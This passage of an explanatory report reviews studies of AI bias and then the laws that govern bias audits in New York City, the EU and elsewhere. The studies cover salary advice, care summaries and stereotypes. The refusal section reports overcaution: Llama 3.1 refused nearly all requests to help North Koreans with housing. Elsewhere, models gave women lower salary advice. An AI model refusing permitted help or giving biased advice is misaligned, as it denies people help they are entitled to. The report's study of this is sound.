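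In the second test, a user described only as male or female gave an answer, and the model said whether it was correct. Wherever the difference was significant, the models accepted the woman's answer more often, even when it was wrong. This leniency can disadvantage women who use chatbots to study, because students learn less when their mistakes go uncorrected.

In the third test, a user about to be interviewed for a job in Denver asked what salary to request first. The jobs were junior or senior posts in five fields, and four models answered each version of the question 30 times. In some cases the models advised women to ask for substantially less than men. They also tended to suggest higher salaries to expatriates and lower ones to refugees. Of 400 comparisons, 111 (28%) showed a statistically significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance. The count ranged from 21 in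 100 for GPT-4o Mini to 34 in 100 for Mixtral 8x22B.

The researchers then combined the traits with the highest average salaries into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher salary suggestions than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. Because the researchers picked the extremes, this result is weak evidence about typical users.

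These counts show how often the advice differed, not by how much. A small but consistent gap can be statistically significant over 30 replies. Advice to ask for less could lower a woman's pay. Suppose a chatbot tells a man to ask for $100,000 and a woman to ask for $90,000 for the same job. If the employer starts at $80,000 and settles halfway, he gets $90,000 and she gets $85,000. The study did not follow real users, who may ignore the advice or bargain differently.

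Models may suggest different salaries for an "expatriate" and a "refugee" because the words imply different careers and experience. That does not explain a difference between women and men. A lower figure for women might reflect what women actually earn, but advice based on that pay gap would help to preserve it.

Few people mention their sex and migration status when they ask about pay, but Sorokovikova and colleagues point out that a chatbot with a memory may already have stored both from earlier conversations. A refugee could get a lower figure without mentioning her background in the question, and she would never see the answers other users got.

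### Care records with the sex swapped

*Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) used real records from a London local authority, in which social workers described the needs of 617 older people. Rickman made a second version of each record with the person's sex changed, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and left out records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models then summarised both versions at six lengths, producing 29,616 summaries.

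Google's Gemma, released in 2024, played down women's needs. Its summaries of the same records contained these words and themes:

| Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |

The overall gap in physical health terms is only about 5%, but some pairs of summaries differed far more. In one pair, the man's summary said he had gone to hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, while the woman's mentioned only "subsequent health complications". In another, the man's summary said he had a "complex medical history", while the woman's described her as a 78-year-old living alone in a town house.

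Rickman searched all the summaries for 54 medical terms to check whether the models had invented illnesses for men or left out illnesses that women had. The search found only 18 invented diagnoses, so omission was the main problem.

Meta's Llama 3, also from 2024, showed no significant difference between the sexes on any measure. Two models from 2019, BART and T5, showed some differences. A council could therefore avoid this bias by testing models before it buys one. It should test them on its own records, because Rickman cites another study that found more gender bias in Llama 3 when it summarised Wikipedia content.

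Gemma's summaries were more negative about men, which an auditor could easily have mistaken for bias against them. Councils allocate care according to need, so a bleaker summary may bring more help. Rickman also excluded a biased tool for measuring tone, which scored otherwise identical texts differently when the sex changed.

The study did not examine care decisions, but a manager who reads that a woman copes well "despite" her impairments may give her fewer hours of help or put her lower in the queue. Meeting her in person should correct some of that impression, but Rickman doubts it would correct all of it.

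### Stereotypes of migrants in Spanish

A model can fall back on stereotypes when it has incomplete information. *SESGO* (Robles, Bernal and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 4,156 questions in Spanish. The 1,344 questions about migrants draw on 35 hostile claims that recur in social media posts from Latin America, where about 6.5 million Venezuelans have settled.

A question of this kind might describe a Venezuelan and a Colombian standing near a shop when a phone disappears, and ask who stole it. The model can choose either person or "unknown". This version is ambiguous, so "unknown" is the only correct answer. A second version adds a fact that shows who stole it.

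The bias score combines how often the model is wrong with whom its errors harm:

score = √[(share wrong)² + (share wrong against migrants − share wrong against locals)²]

The score is negative if the errors mainly harm locals. Suppose a model wrongly blames the migrant in 30% of questions and the local in 10%. It is wrong 40% of the time, and the gap between the two rates is 20 percentage points, so its score is √(0.4² + 0.2²), or 0.45. If it had blamed each of them in 20% of questions, the score would still be 0.40. Much of the score therefore measures guessing rather than hostility to migrants.

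The scores on ambiguous questions were:

| Model | Questions about migrants | Questions about gender |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 Instruct | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| Llama 3.1 Lexi Uncensored | 0.91 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.51 | 0.01 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| DeepSeek R1 (small version) | −0.22 | 0.00 |

Under the formula, Llama 3.1 Instruct could score 0.99 only by guessing on at least 70% of the questions about migrants. Every model did worse on migrants than on gender, but part of the gap may exist only because developers had prepared for the gender questions. Nearly all of those came from an established English test that the developers of Gemini and Claude have used on their own models, while all the questions about migrants were new.

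When the researchers added the missing fact, the scores on migrants shrank to between −0.17 and 0.07 for every model except DeepSeek's. The risk of bias is therefore greatest when someone asks a chatbot to judge a case from an incomplete file.

Robles and colleagues also conclude that bias fixes developed for English do not carry over well to Spanish. On matched ambiguous questions, the two Llama models did have bias scores about 1.5 times as high in Spanish as in English, but GPT-4o mini and Gemini had lower scores in Spanish. None of these questions were about migrants.

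### A Dutch street language

A person's vocabulary can suggest a migration background even if they never mention it. Straattaal ("street language") is a variety of Dutch that developed among young people in cities, with words from Sranan, Moroccan languages, Papiamento and English. *Doekoe*, for example, means money. *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (Oldenhof, Rosseel and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 75 Straattaal words and their standard Dutch equivalents. For each word, the model had to choose between two names, such as Samira and Laura.

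A score of 1 means the model gave every Straattaal word to the name associated with migration and every standard word to the other name. A score of 0 means there was no pattern.

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.87 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.80 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.67 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.55 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.48 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.41 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.05 |

Larger and newer models generally made the strongest associations, but the smaller Gemma model scored higher than the larger one. Forty Dutch speakers who did a shorter version of the task scored 0.84, about the same as the top models.

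Straattaal did develop in communities with many migrants, and a model with more knowledge of Dutch will reflect that, so a high score is not necessarily a sign of prejudice. The ratings of social class are more worrying. On a 100-point scale, six of the seven models placed Straattaal at least 40 points lower than standard Dutch, while human participants placed it 36 points lower.

The models were less negative when they rated the language itself. People rated Straattaal 44 points below standard Dutch, while the models' average gap was about 10. That average includes runs in which the researchers told the model to respond as a Straattaal speaker, which made its rating much more favourable. Without that instruction, the published differences imply a gap of about 25 points.

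### Teenagers as a social problem

In *Representation Bias of Adolescents in AI*, Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024) gave models the beginnings of 15 sentences, such as "At the party, the teenager…", and had each model finish each one 15 times. They then held workshops in which 13 American and 18 Nepalese teenagers completed the same sentences.

| Who completed the sentences | Share describing social problems |
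|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL (English) | 30% |
| Llama 2 (English) | 29% |
| American teenagers | under 4% |
| A small GPT-2 trained on Nepali | 13% |
| Nepalese teenagers | under 1% |

Violence made up about half of the problems in the English models' completions, and others included drug use and mental illness. The teenagers mostly wrote about ordinary things such as school, friends and video games.

Many of the models' completions read like news reports, so news articles in the training data are a likely cause of the bias. Developers value journalism as training data because it is usually factual, but newspapers seldom cover teenagers' everyday lives, so a model can get a false picture of teenagers even from accurate articles.

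The teenagers' own answers are an imperfect standard, since people may leave out violence or illness when they describe their lives to researchers. The sentence test also had no matching sentences about adults, so it cannot show whether the models would write the same way about a grown man at a party. A separate analysis of word associations compared age groups and found that teenagers were linked to violence, rebellion and sex more than other groups were.

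Both English models are old (2019 and 2023), and neither had the further training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Wolfe and colleagues' findings therefore show what models learn from raw text, and what a current chatbot would tell a teenager may differ.

### How safety training can hide a stereotype

Developers usually build a chatbot in two stages. The model first learns to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, and so learns which words go with "teenager" or "refugee". Then people rate its replies, and further training makes the replies they prefer more likely. This second stage rewards acceptable answers but does not find and delete stereotypes in the model. A model can learn to respond politely to a question about refugees and still use an association from the first stage when a refugee asks about pay.

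The second stage of training, which uses human feedback, makes a visible difference. UNESCO's *Challenging systematic prejudices* (2024) compared GPT-2 and Llama 2 with ChatGPT. According to nadja.co's *Generative AI shows clear gender and racial bias, UNESCO finds* (2024), 70% of Llama 2's completions of "a gay person is…" were negative, as were 60% of GPT-2's. ChatGPT, which had gone through this second stage, produced positive or neutral text in over 80% of cases for every group.

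A chatbot can explain a bias correctly and still show it. Adultification bias is the tendency to see Black girls as older and less innocent than white girls of the same age. For *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models* (2025), researchers asked chatbots from OpenAI and Meta what this bias was, and both explained it correctly. The researchers also asked models to rate girls on traits such as innocence and maturity, and on traits such as kindness to check whether a model simply rated one group higher on everything. Princeton CITP's *Aligned Generative Models Exhibit Adultification Bias* reports that the models tested often portrayed Black girls as older, more sexual and more to blame than white girls.

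In the hiring experiments, bias similarly disappeared in simple tests and came back when the instructions resembled an employer's. Robert Wolfe told the University of Washington (2025) that some newer models were less openly toxic, but that underlying biases could persist and affect answers to everyday questions, such as what to buy a 14-year-old nephew.

A model's outputs alone don't show whether training removed a stereotype or only hid it. Llama 3's even-handed summaries of care records could result from either. The difference doesn't affect the people in those records as long as the model stays even-handed in that task, but it matters a great deal to developers, because a hidden stereotype may reappear in the next product.

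### Refusals that escape the score

Safety training also teaches models to refuse some requests, and many bias tests discard refusals before they calculate a score. An invented example shows how this can hide unequal treatment:

| | About migrants | About locals |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 100 | 100 |
| Refused | 60 | 20 |
| Biased answers | 10 | 8 |
| Biased share of answers given | 25% | 10% |
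| Biased share of all requests | 10% | 8% |

If the tester discards refusals, the score shows a gap in biased answers but leaves out that the model refused three times as many requests about migrants. If the tester counts refusals as unbiased answers, the gap nearly disappears, and migrants appear to be treated almost equally even though they got the least help.

Kashif and colleagues tested how Llama 3.1 responded to prompts about Americans and North Koreans, all described as having a current or past mental health condition. On practical matters such as housing assistance, the model refused 58 of 60 prompts about North Koreans and 33 of 60 about Americans. Half the prompts asked about helping and half about declining to help, so Llama 3.1 must have refused at least 28 of the 30 requests to help a North Korean.

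None of the seven scoring methods in the study properly detected the unequal refusals. One dictionary of offensive words seemed to, but only because it listed the word "can", which the software found in "I can't". The other two models tested never refused, so the problem may be limited to certain models. The study proposes a simple remedy, publishing the refusal rate for each group next to the bias score.

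A refusal can protect a group rather than disadvantage it. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to write hateful or demeaning text about 41 groups, using the same 800 requests for each. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 refused more often when the target was Mexican than when it was American, Canadian or French, which gave Mexicans more protection. Among the gender groups, men and women had the least protection in every model except GPT-4o, which showed no significant difference.

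A model that has learned to refuse harmful requests about Mexicans might also refuse harmless requests that contain the word "Mexican". An audit therefore needs both kinds of request, because a high refusal rate is good for a group when the requests are harmful and bad for it when they are harmless.

### From an offensive text to a material loss

The clearest evidence linking stereotypes to decisions comes from a simulated hiring exercise. Oldenhof and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bui and colleagues in which models associated speakers of German dialects with traits such as being uneducated or careless. Those associations also affected which candidates the models chose to hire.

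A model's stereotypes do not always affect its decisions. In the simulated immigration test, GPT-4 stereotyped some nationalities in its written answers but did not penalise them when it chose whom to admit. An auditor may therefore miss insulting stereotypes by checking only a model's decisions, or wrongly expect discriminatory decisions after reading only its written answers.

Salary advice and care summaries are more likely to lead to a material loss than a sentence about a teenager at a party, because someone is likely to act on them. Evidence of what people do after reading them is missing. For care summaries, a council could collect it by showing care managers either the man's or the woman's summary of the same record and comparing how much care they would allocate. Wolfe and colleagues measured only how models describe teenagers, so it is not known whether a school that used such a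 model would treat its pupils worse.

### Two much-quoted figures

UN Women reported that 44% of 133 AI systems showed gender bias and that about 20% of language models' completions were sexist (*AI is already rewriting reality for billions of people*, published before two UN meetings on AI in July 2026). Carmo repeated both figures for UN News in June 2026 (*AI is getting women wrong as gender bias persists, data reveals*). Neither article gives the age of the systems or names the models.

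The 44% figure comes from a 2021 article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. The Center for Equity, Gender & Leadership at the University of California, Berkeley, had collected public examples of biased AI systems going back to 1988, and 59 of the around 133 systems showed gender bias. The list included only systems that somebody had already found to be biased, so the figure doesn't measure what share of all AI systems are biased against women.

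The figure shows that gender bias was common among publicly known cases of AI bias. Of the 59 systems that showed gender bias, 34 also showed racial bias, which is a good reason to test for both together.

The 20% figure comes from UNESCO's 2024 report and applies only to Llama 2, a model from 2023. The Star's *International Women's Day* (2024) reports that the study found "unequivocal evidence of prejudice against women" in all three models it tested, but that GPT-3.5, which then powered the free version of ChatGPT, was the least biased. The 20% figure is therefore not an average for language models, and it can't be used to estimate how often chatbots produce sexist text in 2026.

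It is still useful evidence of what a model can learn from its training text and repeat when nobody has trained it to answer differently. It also matters for other chatbots, because other developers have built dozens of them on Llama 2, and each developer had to decide how much safety training to add.

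## Legal duties to test for bias: New York City's hiring law and the EU AI Act

Journalists, researchers and developers ran most of the tests described so far voluntarily. Since 2023 New York City has required employers to have some hiring software audited for bias. The EU's AI Act will require bias checks on a much wider range of systems, including those that assess welfare and asylum applications, but most of these rules don't apply until December 2027.

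### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores, classifies or recommends candidates and that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. The definition, as quoted in RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), includes any process "derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics" and similar methods.

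New York City's law places the duty on the employer or employment agency that uses the software, not on the company that sells it. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, the employer must commission an independent audit every year, publish a summary on its website and notify candidates at least 10 business days before using the software on them. The research institute Data & Society notes in its *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* that candidates may also request another method of assessment. The city's rules do not require the employer to offer one.

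The summary must describe the data and give the number of applicants, each group's selection rate and its impact ratio:

impact ratio = group's selection rate / selection rate of the group selected most often

If the software selects 30% of women and 40% of men for interview, the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Under US federal guidelines from 1978, a ratio below four-fifths (0.8) is a sign of possible discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer that publishes a ratio of 0.75 has complied with the law and may keep using the software, although a rejected woman could use the figure in a discrimination claim.

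Auditors must calculate the ratio by sex, by racial or ethnic group, and for combinations of the two. An invented example with 500 applicants in each group shows why the combinations matter:

| | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 200 | 40% | 1.00 |
| Hispanic men | 190 | 38% | 0.95 |
| White women | 180 | 36% | 0.90 |
| Hispanic women | 150 | 30% | 0.75 |

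The ratio is 0.85 for all women and 0.89 for all Hispanic applicants, both above four-fifths, so the problem for Hispanic women appears only in the combined figure. In this respect the city's law is better than the Swedish benefits agency's fairness check, which covered one trait at a time.

### What the audits leave out

The audits do not cover age, disability, pregnancy or migration status, so they would not detect the age discrimination alleged in the Workday case, or software that marks down foreign degrees. Auditors may also leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. The law does not cover job advertisements, because it protects only people who have applied.

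The impact ratio also doesn't measure accuracy. If the software picked the best-qualified 40% of men and a random 40% of women, the ratio would be a perfect 1, but many well-qualified women would be passed over for less qualified women.

The ratio also does not reflect the number of applicants. If an employer selects 12 of 40 women and 16 of 40 men, the ratio is 0.75, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in three. With 1,000 applicants of each sex and the same selection rates, the gap would almost certainly not be due to chance.

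The audit has a different weakness when software scores applicants instead of selecting them. The auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants, even if the employer interviews far fewer than half of them. Suppose men's and women's scores form bell curves of equal width, and women's average is a quarter of a standard deviation lower. About 55% of men and 45% of women would score above the median, a ratio of 0.82. If the employer interviewed only the top 5% of applicants, it would interview 6.3% of men and 3.7% of women, a ratio of 0.60.

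Auditors may also combine data from several employers that use the same product. If one employer's settings favour men and another's favour women, the combined ratio could be close to 1 even though both employers discriminate. An employer that already uses the product may rely on such an audit only if it contributed its own data, but its applicants still see only the combined result.

### Few published audits and weak enforcement

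For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had students search the websites of 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

The other employers had not necessarily broken the law. Under the city's rules, it applies only if the software is the sole factor in the decision, counts for more than any other factor or can override other conclusions. An employer whose recruiters give several factors equal weight can decide that the law does not apply, and it doesn't have to announce this. Employers with poor impact ratios have the strongest reason to do so, so the published audits probably understate the bias in hiring software.

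In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its hiring law "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate reports that the state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of possible non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one.

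The department had particular trouble spotting violations when employers disclosed nothing, according to a newsletter from the comptroller reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025). It can't rely on complaints to find these violations, because applicants often do not know that software screened them. The department committed to adopting most of the recommendations, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Inspections would work better if the city also required employers who consider themselves exempt to say so publicly and explain why.

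### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act became law in 2024. It places its main duties on "high-risk" systems, which it defines mostly by use. These are the uses that matter most for women, migrants and refugees:

| Area | High-risk uses |
|---|---|
| Jobs | Targeting job advertisements, filtering applications, assessing candidates, deciding on promotion or dismissal, monitoring workers |
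| Benefits | Assessing eligibility for essential public benefits and services; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Lie detection; assessing the risk a person poses; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications; identifying people, except by checking travel documents |

The European Commission says accuracy and non-discrimination are particularly important in migration because the people affected are often vulnerable and depend on the authorities' decisions. The Act exempts some systems within the listed areas, such as those that perform only a narrow procedural task, but this exemption does not cover systems that profile individuals.

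The European Commission's examples of benefits software outside the high-risk category include a system that only suggests which caseworker should handle an application. A fraud model like Rotterdam's is harder to classify. The better reading of the Act's wording on benefits, which Statewatch's *High-risk systems under the AI Act* reproduces, is that it covers such a model, because the model's score is a judgement about whether a person is receiving money they are not entitled to. An authority might argue otherwise, because the model selects people for investigation and does not itself reduce or reclaim benefits. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) include a section on benefits, but guidelines do not bind the courts.

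The EU AI Act's definition of AI excludes software that only applies rules written entirely by people, even if the software discriminates. The Act would probably not have covered the Dutch student grants profile, because staff chose its indicators. It also does not cover the UK Home Office's tools, because the UK is no longer in the EU.

### Duties on data, oversight and impact assessment

Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the Act with the latest changes marked. A developer of a high-risk system must use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The developer must also examine the data for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to detect, prevent and reduce them. The Act mentions the risk that a system's outputs will influence its later inputs, as happened when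 Rotterdam retrained its model on people the model had selected.

The EU AI Act does not prescribe a fairness measure or a limit that a model must meet. This flexibility is reasonable because a model usually cannot satisfy every measure, but it lets a developer choose the measure on which its model looks best.

Developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, recognise automation bias, and override or stop the systems. Organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary training and authority. The 2026 amendments weakened a related duty on AI literacy. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's knowledge of AI, but do not have to guarantee any particular level, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026).

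Public bodies and private providers of public services must also assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before using it, according to the European Commission's *Article 27*. They must describe who the system is likely to affect, how it could harm them, how people will oversee it and what will happen if something goes wrong, including how people can complain. Banks that score borrowers and companies that price life or health insurance have the same duty. Ordinary private employers do not, so a company could introduce a résumé-screening model without this assessment.

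Organisations may now copy relevant parts of their data protection assessment into the rights assessment. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) welcomes the decision to keep the rights assessment but warns that allowing this copying could narrow it to data protection. For example, an assessment of the Swedish parental benefit model limited to data protection could have found that the agency stored the data securely and had a legal basis for using them, and still missed the disadvantage to women.

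### Using sensitive data to find bias

To test whether a model disadvantages an ethnic minority, a tester needs to know who belongs to that minority. EU data protection law forbids the use of data on ethnic origin, religion or health unless an exception applies. Sex, age and nationality are not in this specially protected category, so a city can test for bias against women, young people or foreign nationals under the ordinary rules. But nationality is a poor substitute for ethnic origin, because many people with a migration background are citizens.

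The AI Act contains an exception that allows organisations to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. *Using sensitive data to de-bias AI systems* (van Bekkum, 2024) analyses the original version, which covered only developers of high-risk systems. The European Union has since extended the exception to organisations that use those systems and to developers and users of other AI. A council that buys a welfare model can now use it to check its own results. The exception allows these additional groups to use sensitive data for this purpose but does not require them to test for bias.

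Anyone who relies on the exception must meet strict conditions:

- The test must be impossible to carry out effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
- The data must have strong security, such as codes in place of names, and technical limits on reuse.
- Only authorised people may have access, and the organisation must document it.
- No other party may receive or access the data.
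- The organisation must delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records must explain why it needed the data and why no other data would do.

The ban on sharing makes outside audits harder. An organisation could probably still do what Amsterdam did, which was to run the journalists' code itself and give them only the totals. The rule may also require deletion too early. Amsterdam thought it had corrected Smart Check, but the bias had changed direction by the time of the live pilot. A council that had deleted its data on ethnic origin after the repair would have to collect them again to detect the change. Still, there is a good reason for the deletion rule, because a register of welfare recipients by ethnic origin would be dangerous in the wrong hands.

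### Exceptions for migration authorities

The Act describes migrants as especially vulnerable but includes several exceptions for the authorities that deal with them. When a system remotely identifies someone by their face or another physical feature, at least two people must normally confirm the match separately before anyone acts on it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this check in migration, asylum, border control and law enforcement if they consider it disproportionate. Some groups of women are more likely to be falsely matched, so a waiver would harm them most.

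Public bodies must normally register their high-risk systems in a public EU database, with a summary of the rights assessment. Migration authorities register theirs in a section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see, and they don't have to include the summary. A lawyer for a refused asylum seeker therefore can't use the database to find out whether the asylum office used an AI system. The need to prevent evasion hardly justifies hiding a tool's existence.

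AI components added before August 2027 to the large EU databases on visas, asylum seekers' fingerprints and border crossings do not have to comply with the AI Act until the end of 2030.

### When the rules apply

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, and the EU adopted the final amendments on 8 July 2026. The EU said the delay was needed because the technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready.

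| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| Prohibited uses of AI | Mostly 2 February 2025 |
| Wider exception for sensitive data in bias tests | 27 July 2026 |
| High-risk rules for jobs, benefits, migration and asylum | 2 December 2027 |
| Older high-risk systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030 at the latest |
| AI in the large EU migration databases | 31 December 2030 |

Older systems in the private sector have no final deadline to comply. If a supplier puts a hiring product on the market before 2 December 2027, the rules apply to it only after a significant change in its design. The supplier can keep selling new copies of the same design after that date without complying. An applicant in 2029 could therefore have less protection when assessed by an old product than by a new one that does the same job.

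### Who has to prove discrimination

Discrimination law already applies to AI systems, regardless of when the AI Act's rules take effect. In EU countries, a claimant must establish facts that suggest discrimination before the burden of proof shifts to the other side. A rejected applicant usually knows only that she was rejected. To support a claim with statistics, she would need to know that software scored her, which employer or supplier controlled it, and how it treated other women and men.

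Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, had this problem before AI was common in hiring. A German company rejected her twice for a software job, and she suspected discrimination based on her sex, age and ethnic origin. In 2012 the EU's Court of Justice held that she had no right to learn whether the company had hired someone else, or why. But the court also held that an employer's complete refusal to provide information could count as one of the facts suggesting discrimination.

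An older judgment, Danfoss (1989), may help more with opaque models. The court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average than men, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A claimant could make the same argument about a secret scoring model, but she would still need average results for women and men, which usually only the organisation or an auditor has.

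The AI Act should make some of this evidence easier to obtain. A person significantly affected by a decision that relied on a high-risk system can ask for an explanation of the system's role. This right formally took effect in August 2026, but it depends on the definition of a high-risk system, which does not apply until December 2027. An explanation of one decision also won't show how the system treats women on average.

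Under the EU AI Act, equality bodies may obtain an AI system's documentation and, if that isn't enough, ask the authority that supervises AI products to organise a test. The 2026 amendments require them to request the documents through that authority, which must respond without undue delay, though they keep any direct powers they have under other laws. EDRi lists this access to documents among the safeguards that the amendments weakened or complicated.

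Germany could have made discrimination claims easier while revising its 2006 equality law. Its parliament first debated a reform bill in June 2026, and the legal affairs committee held a hearing on 5 October. Von Stosch (2026), in *Der lange Weg zu einem wirksamen Diskriminierungsschutz*, finds that the bill only partly achieves its aim of protecting people better. Lorch and Streitbörger criticise it for ignoring discrimination by algorithms, and the trade union federation DGB also objects that people still cannot take legal action collectively.

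A motion in the Bundestag, the German parliament, calls for the equality law to cover state action, including social benefits. It points out that people who sue the state usually carry the full burden of proof. Extending the law would matter for many of the people in this report, because a welfare office or an immigration authority is more likely than a private company to have scored them. Collective action would also help, because an organisation can pay for tests and compare many people's results, as the Dutch women's foundation and Global Witness did in their case against Meta.

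UK courts have gone further in requiring authorities to test for bias. Public bodies there must have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination. In 2020 the Court of Appeal held, in a case brought by Ed Bridges, that South Wales Police had breached this duty because it had never tried to check its face recognition software for unacceptable bias by race or sex. The court also held that the supplier's secrecy about its training data did not release the police from the duty. Bridges didn't have to prove that the software was biased, which makes this kind of claim easier to bring.

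### The retreat in the United States

US federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the US term for indirect discrimination. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which handles complaints from workers, decided to close its pending cases based only on disparate impact. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive its funding.

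The administration argues that these rules push employers to consider race and sex to avoid unequal results, which would be discrimination. The concern has some basis, because an employer with an impact ratio of 0.75 could reach 0.8 by quietly favouring women. But federal law already forbids employers from adjusting test scores or using different pass marks by sex or race. An employer can lawfully improve its ratio by dropping a requirement that the job does not need, which disparate impact rules encourage.

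The president cannot repeal the employment law that Congress passed, so workers can still sue, as they have in the Workday case. Ending federal enforcement matters more where people cannot sue. The Supreme Court ruled in 2001 that individuals cannot sue for disparate impact by race or national origin under the main law against discrimination by organisations that receive federal funds, so they depended on the government to act.

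A 2024 Colorado law would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Before it took effect, CFO Dive reports, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, arguing that the term "algorithmic discrimination" was unconstitutionally vague. In a December 2025 order, the president had also criticised the law, claiming that it might force AI models to produce false results.

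On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for Colorado's AI law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers automated systems used for "consequential decisions" but drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). Users of these systems also no longer need a risk management programme, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* by the campaign group EPIC. Ordinary discrimination law still applies in Colorado, but the replacement does not require employers to look for bias before someone proves it.

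### Whether governments should use risk profiles at all

Amnesty International wants states to go beyond testing. Its *Risk Profiling Systems Used to Identify Potential Offenders Breach International Law* (2026) defines risk profiling as assessing whether a person or group is likely to break a law or rule. The organization's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls on all states to prohibit risk profiling in law enforcement, migration and social security. In other areas, Amnesty would allow it with safeguards, including transparency, remedies and a say for the people affected.

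The AI Act already prohibits systems that predict, solely from a person's profile or personality traits, whether they will commit a crime. Amnesty International's proposal is much broader and would cover every welfare fraud model in this report. Amnesty mainly argues that data about people are never objective, so a model trained on past decisions will repeat past injustice. Alexander Laufer of Amnesty said that technical means cannot fix societal issues.

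Algorithm Audit, a Dutch non-profit organisation, takes a more permissive view. In *Risk Profiling for Social Welfare Reexamination* (2023), its commission of experts and other advisers considered a case based on Rotterdam's model and concluded that a city may use profiling to choose whose welfare to re-examine, but only under strict conditions. The city must not treat a selected person as a suspect, and must choose some people by other methods, such as at random. It must also justify each input and be able to explain the model's results.

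Rotterdam's model, which used hundreds of inputs and decision trees, would not have met these conditions. Amsterdam's simpler model came much closer to meeting them, but the city still could not rule out discrimination. Amnesty can fairly cite this as evidence that careful design may not be enough, although Amsterdam's caseworkers were also biased.

Random checks would treat everyone equally, but the city would need more of them to find the same number of violations. In Rotterdam, random checks found violations in about 21% of cases, while the model's rate may have been about 32%. At those rates, finding 300 violations would take about 1,430 random checks or 940 checks chosen by the model. The random checks would trouble about 1,130 households with no violation, compared with 640 for the model.

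The migrant mother in the journalists' test would still be better off with random checks. People with her profile had a 26% chance of scoring among the highest 3,000. If the city checked 940 of those 3,000 at random, her chance of being checked would be about 8%. If it instead made 1,430 random checks among all 30,000 recipients, her chance would be just under 5%, the same as everyone else's. A ban would mean more needless checks in total but fewer for the people the model scored highest.

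Cities can sometimes avoid this choice by checking facts instead of predicting behaviour, as the Swedish agency now does when it compares benefit claims with employers' records of absence. Such checks would probably remain legal under Amnesty's proposed ban, because they test a specific claim. But the ban would cover profiles that staff write by hand, such as the one used for Dutch student grants. The AI Act's definition of AI excludes these profiles.
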